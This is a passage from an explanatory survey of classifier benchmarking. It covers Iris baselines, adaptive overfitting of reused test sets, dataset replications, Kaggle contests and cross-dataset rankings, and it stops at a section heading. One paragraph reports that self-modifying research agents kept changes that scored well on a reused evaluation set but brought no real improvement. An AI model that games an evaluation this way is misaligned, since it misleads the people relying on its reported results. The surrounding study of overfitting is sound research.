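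He also doubted that older methods cope better with drift. Most newer methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data, and a user who expects drift can turn it down. The plain linear discriminant has no such setting, and it fails completely when there are more measurements per case than there are cases, as often happens in genetics.

In another *Comment*, Stine (2006) wanted to see real cases in which complex models had failed. He also showed how easy it is to invent an example that supports the opposite conclusion. He constructed four measurements, all equally related to the outcome, that explain 11%, 33%, 56% and then 100% of its variance as they enter the model one by one, so the last measurement adds the most.

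The best support for simple models came from the credit industry. According to Gayler (2006), in a third *Comment*, academics regularly propose new methods for credit scoring and lenders rarely adopt them, even though a small improvement would be worth a great deal. The oldest data used to build a model are commonly three years old when a lender starts using it, and the model may then stay in use for three more years. Lenders have good reason to adopt anything that works better, so their preference for simple models suggests that the newer methods offer little practical advantage, at least in lending.

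Holte, who invented 1R, mostly agreed with the article in his reply, *Elaboration on Two Points Raised in "Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress"* (Holte, 2006). He added results for decision trees that apply no tests, one test or two. On Iris their accuracies were 33.3%, 91.9% and 95.7%, so the second test added much less than the first. But on four of the 15 data sets the second test added more than the first. On chess endgames, the first added 13.9 percentage points and the second added 20.8.

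Holte also described an exception to the claim that uncertainty outweighs small differences. When a user doesn't know how common each class will be, or how serious each kind of error will be, a graph can show the expected cost of two classifiers for every combination. On a table of Japanese credit applications, 1R had the lower expected cost in about half of the range and C4.5 in the rest. A user who knows roughly which half applies can choose between them. Holte admitted that the graph doesn't help when the cases within a class change.

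In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand accepted the zip code example and suggested that he saw the glass as half empty while Friedman saw it as half full. He maintained his view for cases where the population changes, arguing that if a new method reduces errors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a slight change in the population could make the improvement irrelevant.

### Images, speech and text

How close a simple rule comes to the best method depends heavily on the measure used. In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues published results on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. A linear classifier misread 12% of the test digits, and their best single neural network misread 0.8%. The linear classifier made 15 times as many errors, yet by Hand's measure it achieved 87% of the attainable improvement, about the same as on the vehicle outlines.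 The ratio of errors is clearly the better guide for sorting mail.

Later benchmarks showed larger gaps between methods. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a deep neural network failed to include the right label among its five guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best competing entry. Neural networks soon overtook older methods in speech recognition and translation too. A linear rule based on word counts can separate positive film reviews from negative ones fairly well, but it can't translate text.

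Unlike Iris, these problems don't come with measurements chosen by a person. In the *Rejoinder*, Hand conjectures that complicated boundaries between classes are rare in real tables because people record variables they expect to separate the classes. In a photograph, by contrast, one pixel reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows, so the method has to find useful combinations of pixels itself. Neural networks made their largest gains on problems of this kind. Hand's conclusion therefore holds fairly well for tables of well-chosen measurements but badly for raw images, sound and text.

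### Papers that leave out the simple rule

Researchers still report Iris scores for new classifiers, and many don't say how well a simple rule would do. Ganguly and Bhattacharjee (2023), in *Restricted Bayesian Neural Network*, report 99.3% for their network on a test of ten flowers, compared with 95.8% and 92.6% for two other networks. Accuracy on a single test of ten flowers can only be a multiple of 10%, so these figures must come from some other calculation, which the paper doesn't explain. Even a perfect score on ten flowers would be compatible with a true accuracy of 72%.

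The paper doesn't compare its new network with any linear method. Fisher's discriminant gets 98.7% by resubstitution, which isn't strictly comparable with a test score, and 98.0% in cross-validation, which is fairer. The new network seems to improve on the state of the art by 3.5 points, but given either of these figures, the more likely explanation is that the two rival networks did badly on an easy problem.

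The network's main selling point is that it stores only eight parameters, while competing methods store 16 and 32. The petal-width rule needs just two cutoffs. If it were given ten randomly chosen Iris flowers, it would also classify all ten correctly about two times in three.

In *Self-organizing Architecture of Receptron Units*, Radice, Casaccia and colleagues (2026) present a classifier designed for cheap, low-power chips. It classifies 90.0% of Iris flowers correctly in five-fold cross-validation, using 48 multiplications per flower. They compare this with 94.7% for a support vector classifier and 89.4% for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), and call the result compatible with standard baselines. 1R got 93.5% with different splits and needs no multiplications. The classifier may well have advantages on other problems, such as adapting to a drifting sensor, but its Iris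 score doesn't provide evidence of them.

When methods score close to 100%, the differences between them are too small to interpret. *Classification using quantum kernels in a radial basis function network* (2025) compares five methods on 45 test flowers. Three classified every flower correctly, and the other two missed one each. In *Artificial Liver Classifier*, Jumaah, Ali and Rashid (2025) report up to 100% accuracy for a method modelled on the liver. They describe it as surpassing logistic regression, a standard linear method, though logistic regression leaves very little room for improvement on Iris.

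A paper can include a baseline in one sentence. *Harnessing intuitive local evolution rules for physical learning* (2025) reports just over 93% accuracy on Iris for a new learning system and mentions that logistic regression can reach 98%. The comparison shows that the system learns but isn't especially accurate.

Simple baselines can also be hard to beat on other tabular data sets. *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?* (2026) compared methods for generating artificial rows of data. It scored each method by training a classifier on the artificial rows and testing it on real ones. In 40 of 49 combinations of data set and training size, the best simple method beat every deep neural network.

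*Iris Data and Fisher's Assumption* (Shinmura, 2016) recommends no longer using Iris for evaluation. Its argument rests on versicolor and virginica alone, since anyone can separate setosa on a scatter plot. This advice is sound for anyone trying to show that a new method is more accurate than existing ones. Iris can still expose a faulty program, since a classifier that scores well below 93% is doing worse than a simple rule based on one petal measurement.

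## What happens when a test set is reused for years and then collected again

By 1999, perhaps a thousand papers had used the same 150 flowers. When many methods are compared on the same test cases, the best score probably reflects luck as well as a good method. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a score that comes from choosing methods by their results on the same test set, and it disappears on new cases.

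If 1,000 classifiers each have a true accuracy of 96% and make unrelated errors, each has about a 1 in 460 chance of classifying all 150 flowers correctly. The chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is 89%. A researcher who published only that classifier's result would overstate its accuracy by four percentage points.

### How lucky the best of many methods can be

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a measured accuracy q is likely to be from the true accuracy p on n test cases:

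P(|q − p| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The right-hand side resembles the tail of a normal distribution. The variance of q is p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n), and the tail of a normal distribution with variance 1/(4n) shrinks like exp(−2nε²).

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For k classifiers, the chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2k exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

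ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / (2n))

With 95% probability, all k scores are within ε of the true accuracies, including the score of the apparent winner.

| Classifiers tested | Margin for 150 cases | Margin for 10,000 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 18.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2 points | 3.0 points |

The number of classifiers, k, affects the margin much less than the number of cases does, because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm. The margin for a million classifiers tested on 10,000 cases is smaller than the margin for a single classifier tested on 150.

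These margins are worst cases, because they allow for accuracies near 50%, where scores vary most, and for classifiers with unrelated errors. A classifier with a true accuracy of 96% can't score more than four points too high, and real classifiers tend to misclassify the same flowers, which makes it less likely that any of them will score far above its true accuracy by chance.

Steven Salzberg warned in 1997 that significance tests have the same problem. He was writing about how to compare classifiers, with the UCI data sets in mind. If a hundred groups compare the same two equally good methods at the 5% level, about five will find a significant difference, and those five are the most likely to publish.

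### When each method depends on earlier scores

The formula assumes that researchers chose all k classifiers before seeing any scores. In practice, they try a change, keep it if the score goes up, and then build on it.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that takes this to an extreme. Suppose a contest's test cases fall into two equally common classes, and the organizers keep the labels secret but announce the accuracy of every submission. A contestant who knows nothing about the problem submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists for each case. Each kept list agrees with the secret labels slightly more than half the time, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

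With 150 test cases, the final vote would get about 93% of the labels right, but on new cases it would still be right half the time. If the contestant had fixed 1,000 lists in advance and picked the best, the chance of a score above 69% would have been at most 5%. With 10,000 test cases, the attack would score only about 57%.

The formula fails here because it counts too few classifiers. A score on n cases can take n + 1 values, and the contestant can react differently to each. After k submissions there are up to (n + 1)ᵏ possible histories, each leading to a different classifier, and the bound has to cover all of them. Replacing k in the formula with that number gives a margin that grows roughly with the square root of k instead of the square root of log k. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack achieves this faster growth.

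In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published procedures for answering such adaptive questions much more accurately. As Blum and Hardt explain, the most accurate one needs an impractical amount of computation. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient procedure can stay accurate for many more than n² adaptively chosen questions.

Blum and Hardt avoid this limit by accurately estimating only the best result so far, which is all a leaderboard needs. Their Ladder algorithm reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Most submissions therefore produce no new information. If the margin is one percentage point, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, so the number of possible histories of reported scores grows far more slowly. The error then depends on k only through its logarithm.

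They also tested a version that sets the margin automatically by requiring an improvement of at least one standard error. In a simulated contest with 4,000 scored cases, the attack produced only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest, the algorithm ranked the leaders almost exactly as the organisers had.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it. If they use a test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats the previous best, they learn little about the individual cases in the test set.

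### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, collected again

Researchers can measure the damage from reuse by collecting a new test set with the original procedure and testing old methods on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for two image benchmarks that had been used intensively for almost ten years.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that supplied the originals. Two of them followed the instructions given to the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered candidate photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, picked out the images that showed a given class from grids of 48. The final ImageNet test set had 10,000 images.

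They then ran published classifiers from a decade of research on both versions. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new images.

| Benchmark | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
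| | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss equalled about five years of progress. The models' rankings hardly changed, though. The new accuracies were close to a linear function of the old ones, with a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, so each one-point improvement on the original test set corresponded to an improvement of more than one point on the new one.

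### Why accuracy fell but rankings held

Recht and colleagues divide each drop in accuracy into three parts. Sampling error is only about one point for tests of this size. The adaptivity gap is how much a classifier's score on the old test set exceeds its true accuracy on images of the same kind. The distribution gap is the rest, and arises if the new images are systematically harder.

Later classifiers come from more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so adaptive overfitting should make them lose more accuracy on the new one. They lost fewer points than earlier classifiers, and the team concluded that the losses came mainly from a difference in distribution between the two test sets.

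The slopes need some care, because a harder test set can produce them without making later classifiers any more robust. Recht and colleagues give a simple model of this. Each image has a difficulty τ, and the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier with skill s gets an image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy over the whole test set is then

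Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale. On CIFAR-10, a shift of 0.45 turns 98.4% into 95.5% and 85.6% into 73.0%, almost exactly the drops observed for the best and worst classifiers. The best classifiers lost fewer points because they were close to 100%, where the same shift has less effect. The results fit a harder test set and show no sign of an extra loss for the most heavily tuned classifiers. They can't exclude adaptive overfitting that inflated every classifier's score equally, as the team acknowledges.

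The choice of images had a large effect. The team recorded each candidate image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates.

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
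| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched set should have been about as hard. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that a statistical error in the matching made the matched set harder.

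About ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Suppose seven out of ten workers pick an image. If it comes from ImageNet, whose creators had already removed most unclear pictures, its true frequency is probably higher than 0.7. If it comes from the unfiltered Flickr pool, where unclear pictures are common, its true frequency is probably lower. Matching old and new images on measured frequency therefore pairs clear old images with less clear new ones. In their simplified model, ten workers per image would give a test set that is 71% what the researchers wanted and 29% like the unfiltered pool.

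Engstrom and colleagues showed each image in both sets to 40 new workers. The originals had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the replacements 80.7%, though the earlier study had found the replacements slightly clearer. The error is also visible in the earlier study's own data, where matching with five workers per image instead of ten increased the drop in accuracy from 12 points to 14.

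After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues attribute 8.1 points of an average 11.7-point drop to the difference in selection frequency. The other 3.6 points (±1.5) could come from adaptive overfitting, other differences between the images, or both. Separating these causes would require new images from the original collection process. Two other corrections, which they consider incomplete, leave 4.6 and 5.7 points unexplained.

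The correction supports the view that reuse did limited damage. It weakens Recht and colleagues' other conclusion, that classifiers fail on images only slightly harder than the originals, because the new images were harder than the team realised.

### The lost MNIST digits

A cleaner test would use cases that the original creators collected but set aside. MNIST, the benchmark of handwritten digits, nearly provided such a test by accident. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost.

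In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the MNIST test digits from the public archive of handwriting behind the data set. They started from a two-paragraph description and some old code, and adjusted their procedure until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel. Classifiers made practically the same number of errors on the reconstructed copies of the 10,000 official test digits as on the originals, so the reconstruction didn't make the digits harder to classify. The table gives error rates for classifiers trained on MNIST.

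| Classifier | Official 10,000 digits | Recovered 50,000 digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model tested | 0.24% | 0.32% |

All the error rates rose by less than half a percentage point. The order stayed the same except that VGG-11 and ResNet-18 changed places, and the difference between those two is well within the noise.

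Adaptive overfitting may not explain the whole increase. Nearest neighbours has very little to tune, yet its error rate rose too. Half of the official test digits come from only 48 writers, so that test set may have been slightly easier by chance. The classifiers also make many of the same errors, so the seven increases are much weaker evidence than seven independent experiments would be.

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable rankings to testing every classifier on the same digits, which allows paired comparisons like McNemar's test. In their example, one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170. Only one of the two is right on 50 of the digits, and the second classifier is right on 40 of those. This difference remains significant even if it is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first classifier's 2% error rate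 is half a percentage point either way, too wide to distinguish it from the second's 1.7%. A reused test set can therefore still show which method is better long after its absolute scores have become unreliable.

### A hundred and twenty contests

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests, has run the same experiment many times. It divides each test set at random into a public part, which determines the scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. Contestants can adapt their models to the public part but get no feedback on the private part until the contest ends.

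*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was within two points and was about as likely to favour the private score as the public one.

Five contests had larger gaps, and all five had unusual test sets. The organisers of one confirmed that its split was not properly random. Another had about 4,000 cases, but they came from brain recordings of just seven people. In each of the other three, the public or private part of the test set was small, with 90, 100 or 209 cases.

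Among the top tenth of submissions, the researchers found that public and private scores differed by about one point in two of the four largest contests. In a speech recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public cases, the private scores were higher. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the public scores were higher. That contest had 59,657 public cases, which gives a single score a standard error of about 0.2 points, so some of the gap is probably due to overfitting rather than chance.

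Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, though they say a firm recommendation would need broader evidence.

### Tuning on the test set deliberately

Many researchers choose settings and report results on the same cases, partly because the organisers of some benchmarks keep the official test labels secret. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of this by training 36,000 models. On each of five benchmarks, they took eight kinds of model and tried 30 random settings for each, such as learning rates and random seeds. They chose the best setting either on separate validation data or directly on the test set, and repeated the whole procedure 30 times with new splits.

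| Benchmark | Examples available | Average gain from tuning on the test set | Changes in ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 points | none |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 points | one neighbouring pair |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 points | one neighbouring pair |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 0.7 to 1.6 points | none |
| RTE (logical implication) | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 points | none |

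The gains were mostly larger on the smaller benchmarks, as the formula predicts. On CIFAR-10, the researchers also tested the chosen settings on the 2,000 images that Recht and colleagues collected, where the advantage could no longer be distinguished from noise.

The rankings stayed almost the same only because all eight kinds of model were tuned on the test set. When only one was tuned this way, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. Readers can't rely on a ranking that mixes papers that tuned on the test set with papers that didn't, unless they know which are which.

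Fregonara and colleagues chose all the settings at random, without looking at earlier scores. Their experiment therefore measures the milder problem, in which the candidates are fixed in advance. They note that a search that learns from each result could overfit more.

Automated research agents learn from each result. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep changes that score well on a reused evaluation set. Even with 10,000 evaluation cases, one existing method accepted 71 changes that brought no real improvement. A test set that seemed large enough for human contests may be too small for agents that adapt much more persistently.

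### Why the damage is usually small

Recht and colleagues considered the Ladder as an explanation for the lack of overfitting on image benchmarks but had little evidence for it. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds a limit to this explanation. Some leaderboards report several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, and let users weight them as they like. Over part of the range the paper studies, the number of test cases needed for safe reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria, even if the leaderboard responds only to improvements.

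Another explanation is that researchers choose from a fairly small set of methods. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) develops this idea for research agents, and cites a 2021 proposal by Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang. Arora and Zhang imagine describing a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to specify the model, it is one of about a million that the researcher could have described. The bound for a million fixed classifiers then applies, however many test scores the researcher saw. That bound is three percentage points for a test set of 10,000 cases and 24 for a test set of 150.

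### Collecting the irises again

None of these explanations helps much with a test set as small as Iris. With the correction that Yadav and Bottou use, one of 1,000 comparisons would need at least 16 disagreements, all favouring the same method, to be statistically significant. Fisher's discriminant makes only three errors in cross-validation, so another method could be right where it is wrong at most three times.

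Fisher's method is largely safe from adaptive overfitting, because he derived its formula in 1936 without counting errors. Later methods with scores of 99% or 100% are more suspect. A researcher can get such a score without changing the method. Suppose the discriminant always misclassifies the same three flowers. A random test set of 30 flowers then has a 51% chance of containing none of them, and five random splits give a 97% chance of at least one perfect score.

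A single split can be just as misleading. In *Simple Analysis of the Anderson/Fisher Iris Data*, Dalby trained a decision tree on 120 of the flowers. The tree was about 90% accurate in cross-validation on those 120, then classified all 30 test flowers correctly.

New flowers would settle the question, but nobody can repeat the original collection exactly without knowing where the virginica grew. Even if someone found that colony, species and site would still be confounded in the original table. Fisher warned that the virginica came from a different colony than the other two species, so a difference between them could come from the species, the site, or both, and no analysis of the 150 flowers can determine which.

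The effect on a classifier could be large. Suppose a new colony of virginica had petals and sepals 10% shorter than those in the table. A rule that uses petal length alone, with a cutoff halfway between the species' means, would misclassify about 42% of these flowers, compared with about 10% of virginica like Fisher's. The discriminant built from petal and sepal length would misclassify about 18%, up from about 7%. These error rates assume normal distributions. The 10% shift is invented, but Anderson did find large differences between neighbouring colonies.

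Anderson's earlier measurements could show how large such shifts are. His 1928 paper, "The Problem of Species in the Northern Blue Flags", has data on versicolor and virginica from dozens of places. The anonymous web page *Anderson Iris Data 1928* is useful mainly as a pointer to that paper. The page's code lists 65 samples of virginica (1,593 plants) and 24 of versicolor (571 plants), which Anderson collected between 1924 and 1928, from Alabama to Nova Scotia.

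Anderson's counts of flowers in each size range are enough to estimate the average and approximate range for each place. If the length intervals are 0.4 cm wide, as in the web page's code, treating each flower as being at the middle of its interval adds only about 0.02 cm to the uncertainty of the average of 25 flowers. A researcher could therefore use the 1928 paper to see whether Fisher's virginica were typical and how much of the difference between his two groups might come from the sites.

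The counts can't serve as a replication test set because they don't show which petals and sepals belong together, and a discriminant depends heavily on that pairing. The table below uses Fisher's versicolor and virginica and changes only the pairing, keeping the means and variances of petal and sepal length fixed.

| How petals and sepals are paired | Separation of the species, in standard deviations | Expected error rate |
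| --- | --- | --- |
| As in the real flowers | 3.0 | 7% |
| At random | 1.6 | 21% |
| In order of size | 4.5 | 1% |

The web page's author paired the measurements roughly in order of size. The totals for the four measurements disagreed, so the author moved or removed some values to make them match. A discriminant would probably score better on this reconstruction than on real flowers, and its score wouldn't show whether the results on Fisher's table hold up.

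A rule that uses a single measurement doesn't need the pairing, so the 1928 counts could give it a rough test. But the petal-width rule's cutoff, between 1.7 and 1.8 cm, falls inside an interval in the web page's code that runs from about 1.65 to 1.85 cm and contains many flowers. If Anderson's tables use the same intervals, they can give only upper and lower limits for the rule's accuracy.

Versicolor and virginica grow together in part of their range, so a botanist could measure both at the same site on the same day, and repeat this at several sites. The new data set would differ from Fisher's, but it would improve on the original by separating the effect of species from the effect of site.

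## Whether a ranking of methods carries over to other problems

Testing Fisher's discriminant on new irises from several sites would show whether it still works on irises, but not which method to try on loan applications or blood tests. Rankings of methods held on the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but those versions covered the same problems as the originals. To find out whether a ranking holds on different problems, researchers have to run the same methods on many data sets and combine the results.

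### How a collection of data sets produces a ranking

The simplest way to combine results across data sets is to average each method's accuracy. A common alternative is to average its rank, where the most accurate method on each data set gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. For a pair of methods, researchers also report the win rate, the share of data sets on which one beats the other.

These summaries can disagree. The accuracies below are invented.

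| Data set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 95 | 88 | 76 | 91 | 83 | 70 | 67 | 81.4 |
| Method B | 96 | 89 | 78 | 92 | 84 | 62 | 60 | 80.1 |

Method A has the higher mean, but B scores higher on five of the seven data sets, which gives it the better average rank, 1.29 against 1.71. Without data sets 6 and 7, B also has the higher mean, 87.8% against 86.6%. Removing only one of them leaves A ahead, so the order reverses only when two of the seven data sets, or 29%, are removed. In *Position*, a paper about exaggerated claims in machine learning, Oh (2026) calls this share the breakdown point and uses it to judge how secure a lead is.

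A ranking based on win rates can reverse just as easily. If one method beats another on four of seven data sets, it loses three to two once a researcher drops two of the data sets it won.

Average ranks also depend on which methods are in the comparison. Suppose A beats B on three of five data sets, which gives A an average rank of 1.4 and B 1.6. Now add method C, a slightly worse copy of B. On the three data sets where A wins, the order is A, B, C. On the other two it is B, C, A. B's average rank is still 1.6, but A's is now 1.8, so B now ranks ahead of A although neither method's accuracy has changed.

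### 179 classifiers on 121 data sets

Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, tried to avoid a biased choice of problems by using most of the classification data sets in the UCI repository. They left out 57 of the 165 listed in March 2013, mostly because of size or format, and added four of their own on fish egg cells. Some data sets have several columns that can serve as the class, which brought the total to 121 problems, including Iris.

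A random forest had the best average rank among the 179 classifiers, at 32.9. The best classifier of any other kind, with an average rank of 36.8, was a support vector machine, which places the boundary between classes to leave the widest possible margin. On 102 of the 121 data sets, the random forest reached more than 90% of the best accuracy achieved by any classifier.

The same forest was the most accurate classifier on only 12 data sets. An extreme learning machine, a type of neural network that is quick to train, was the most accurate on 16, but its average rank was 39.6 because it did less well on the others. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had not expected one method to be best on every data set, and they cite a theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996. If every possible labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, the training data contain no information about them, and all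 methods do equally well on average. A ranking of methods therefore depends on which kinds of problem actually occur.

The ranking of methods on Iris did not predict their ranking on the whole collection well. Fisher's linear discriminant is hard to beat on Iris, but its average rank over the 121 data sets was 72.4, which puts it about 57th. 1R, which nearly matches a decision tree on Iris, had an average rank of 132.1 and finished near the bottom.

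A method's rank also depended on the program that ran it. Two versions of the same support vector machine, both built on the LibSVM software library, had average ranks of 36.8 and 52.6. That gap is four times the gap between the best random forest and the best support vector machine.

### A lead of 0.007 points

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues concluded that random forests were clearly the best family of classifiers. Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016) found mistakes in the testing and disputed the conclusion in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*

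The main mistake affected 102 of the data sets. For each one, the original team split the cases into two halves, trained on one half, and chose the settings that scored best on the other. They then measured accuracy by four-fold cross-validation on all the cases, including the half used to choose the settings. The four test sets also overlapped. In the smallest data set, which describes ten trains, six of the trains never appeared in any test set.

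Some classifiers also failed to run on some data sets, and the original team left those data sets out of the failing classifier's mean. Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the means on the data sets that all eight leading classifiers completed. The table below shows five of the eight.

| Classifier | Average rank, all 121 | Average rank, 55 two-class sets | Mean accuracy, published | Mean accuracy, recalculated |
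| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, top-ranked version | 32.9 | 44.2 | 81.96% | 81.32% |
| Random forest, wider tuning | 33.1 | 44.7 | 82.30% | 81.78% |
| Support vector machine | 36.8 | 47.2 | 81.81% | 81.30% |
| Random forest, untuned | 39.4 | 54.9 | 81.93% | 81.58% |
| Extreme learning machine | 39.6 | 51.4 | 81.96% | 81.84% |

The three forests are one program with different settings, so their high rankings are not three separate successes. The top-ranked forest beat the support vector machine on 56 data sets and lost on 55. Its mean accuracy was 0.007 percentage points higher over the 119 data sets that both completed. A Wilcoxon test comparing the two gives p = 0.8.

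Fernández-Delgado and colleagues defended the random forest's lead by adding up the margins, reporting that it won by a total of 193.8 points and lost by a total of 139.8. Wainberg and colleagues showed that these totals were for the version of the forest with wider tuning. The top-ranked version won by a total of 220.4 points and lost by a total of 219.6.

Of the nine classifiers ranked just below the top-ranked forest, only two were significantly less accurate. One of these was a committee of small neural networks, but its p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence after nine comparisons. On the 55 data sets with two classes, that committee had the best average rank of all 179 classifiers, and the top-ranked forest came fifth. A researcher interested only in two-class problems would therefore draw a different conclusion from the same experiment.

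The tuning mistake probably didn't create the random forest's good result. The untuned forest had no settings to choose, so it gained nothing from the reused cases, and its recalculated mean was still within 0.3 points of the highest. The researchers did tune the support vector machine and the extreme learning machine, so a cleaner experiment might have widened the forest's lead. It would still be hard to call the forest clearly the best, because the leading methods are so close.

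### How varied are the UCI problems?

In a 2014 paper, Núria Macià and Ester Bernadó-Mansilla criticised how researchers use the UCI repository. According to a summary by Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, the pair argued that the choice of data sets can bias a comparison, and that nobody designed the repository as a complete and reliable set of standard problems. In earlier work, they had suggested that a classifier may outperform others only on problems of a certain complexity.

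Using the whole repository prevents researchers from picking data sets that suit their method, but it doesn't make the collection representative. The 121 problems range from 10 to 130,064 rows and from 2 to 100 classes, but they are less varied in origin. Five come from one table of about a hundred Pittsburgh bridges, with a different column as the class each time. Three use different measurements of the leaves of the same hundred plant species, and four are heart disease records from different places. An average over the collection gives the bridges five times as much weight as the Adult census table, which has 48,842 rows.

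Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured how much the choice of problems matters for larger models. They used SuperGLUE, a benchmark whose headline score is the average over eight language tasks, and recalculated the ranking of about 55 models for every possible subset of those tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and the order of the top three models was different for almost every one of these sets.

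They did the same for 32 image models on a benchmark of 19 tasks. They compared rankings using Kendall's correlation, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation between a single task's ranking and the overall ranking averaged about 0.60, which means they agreed on about 80% of pairs on average. For some tasks the correlation was negative.

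On the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of tasks with very long inputs, the overall winner didn't come first on any individual task. The paper lists four cases in which one task is left out, and the winner changed in two of them.

Dehghani and colleagues call this a lottery because a method's success depends partly on which tasks researchers have adopted. Their SuperGLUE result probably exaggerates how much the choice of tasks affects the ranking. Many of the 55 models are variants of the transformer, so they may differ little in ability. Random differences between training runs would then also change the winner, and the analysis doesn't separate this effect from that of the tasks.

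### Rules that exclude Iris

Later collections have explicit entry rules. *OpenML Benchmarking Suites* (2017) presented a set of 100 classification problems, each with at least 500 rows. Its successor, OpenML-CC18, has 72. OpenML's *Benchmark suites* explains the size limits as a way to focus on medium-sized data sets. *Data vs classifiers, who wins?* (2021) lists the rules in full, and the main ones are:

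- The table has 500 to 100,000 rows and at most 5,000 columns.
- Every class has at least 20 cases, and the smallest class is more than 5% of the size of the largest.
- No single column is enough to classify every case correctly, and a decision tree doesn't reach 100% in ten-part cross-validation.
- The data have a known source, are not artificial, and are not part of a larger data set.
- Nobody has made the problem by merging several classes into two.

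Iris has only 150 rows, so it fails the size rule. It would pass the rules on difficulty, since neither petal width alone nor a decision tree classifies every flower correctly. The 2014 comparison's list of 121 problems includes 55 with fewer than 500 rows, so the size rule alone would remove nearly half.

OpenML also has a two-class table called "iris", in which versicolor and virginica form a single class. OpenML tags it as trivial, because a single cut on one measurement separates setosa from the rest. This version breaks the rules on size, difficulty and merged classes, yet it has more than 1,100 recorded runs. Only the version number distinguishes the two tables by name, so a researcher who assumes the later version is a correction will get a much easier problem.

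### How 1,053 data sets became 51

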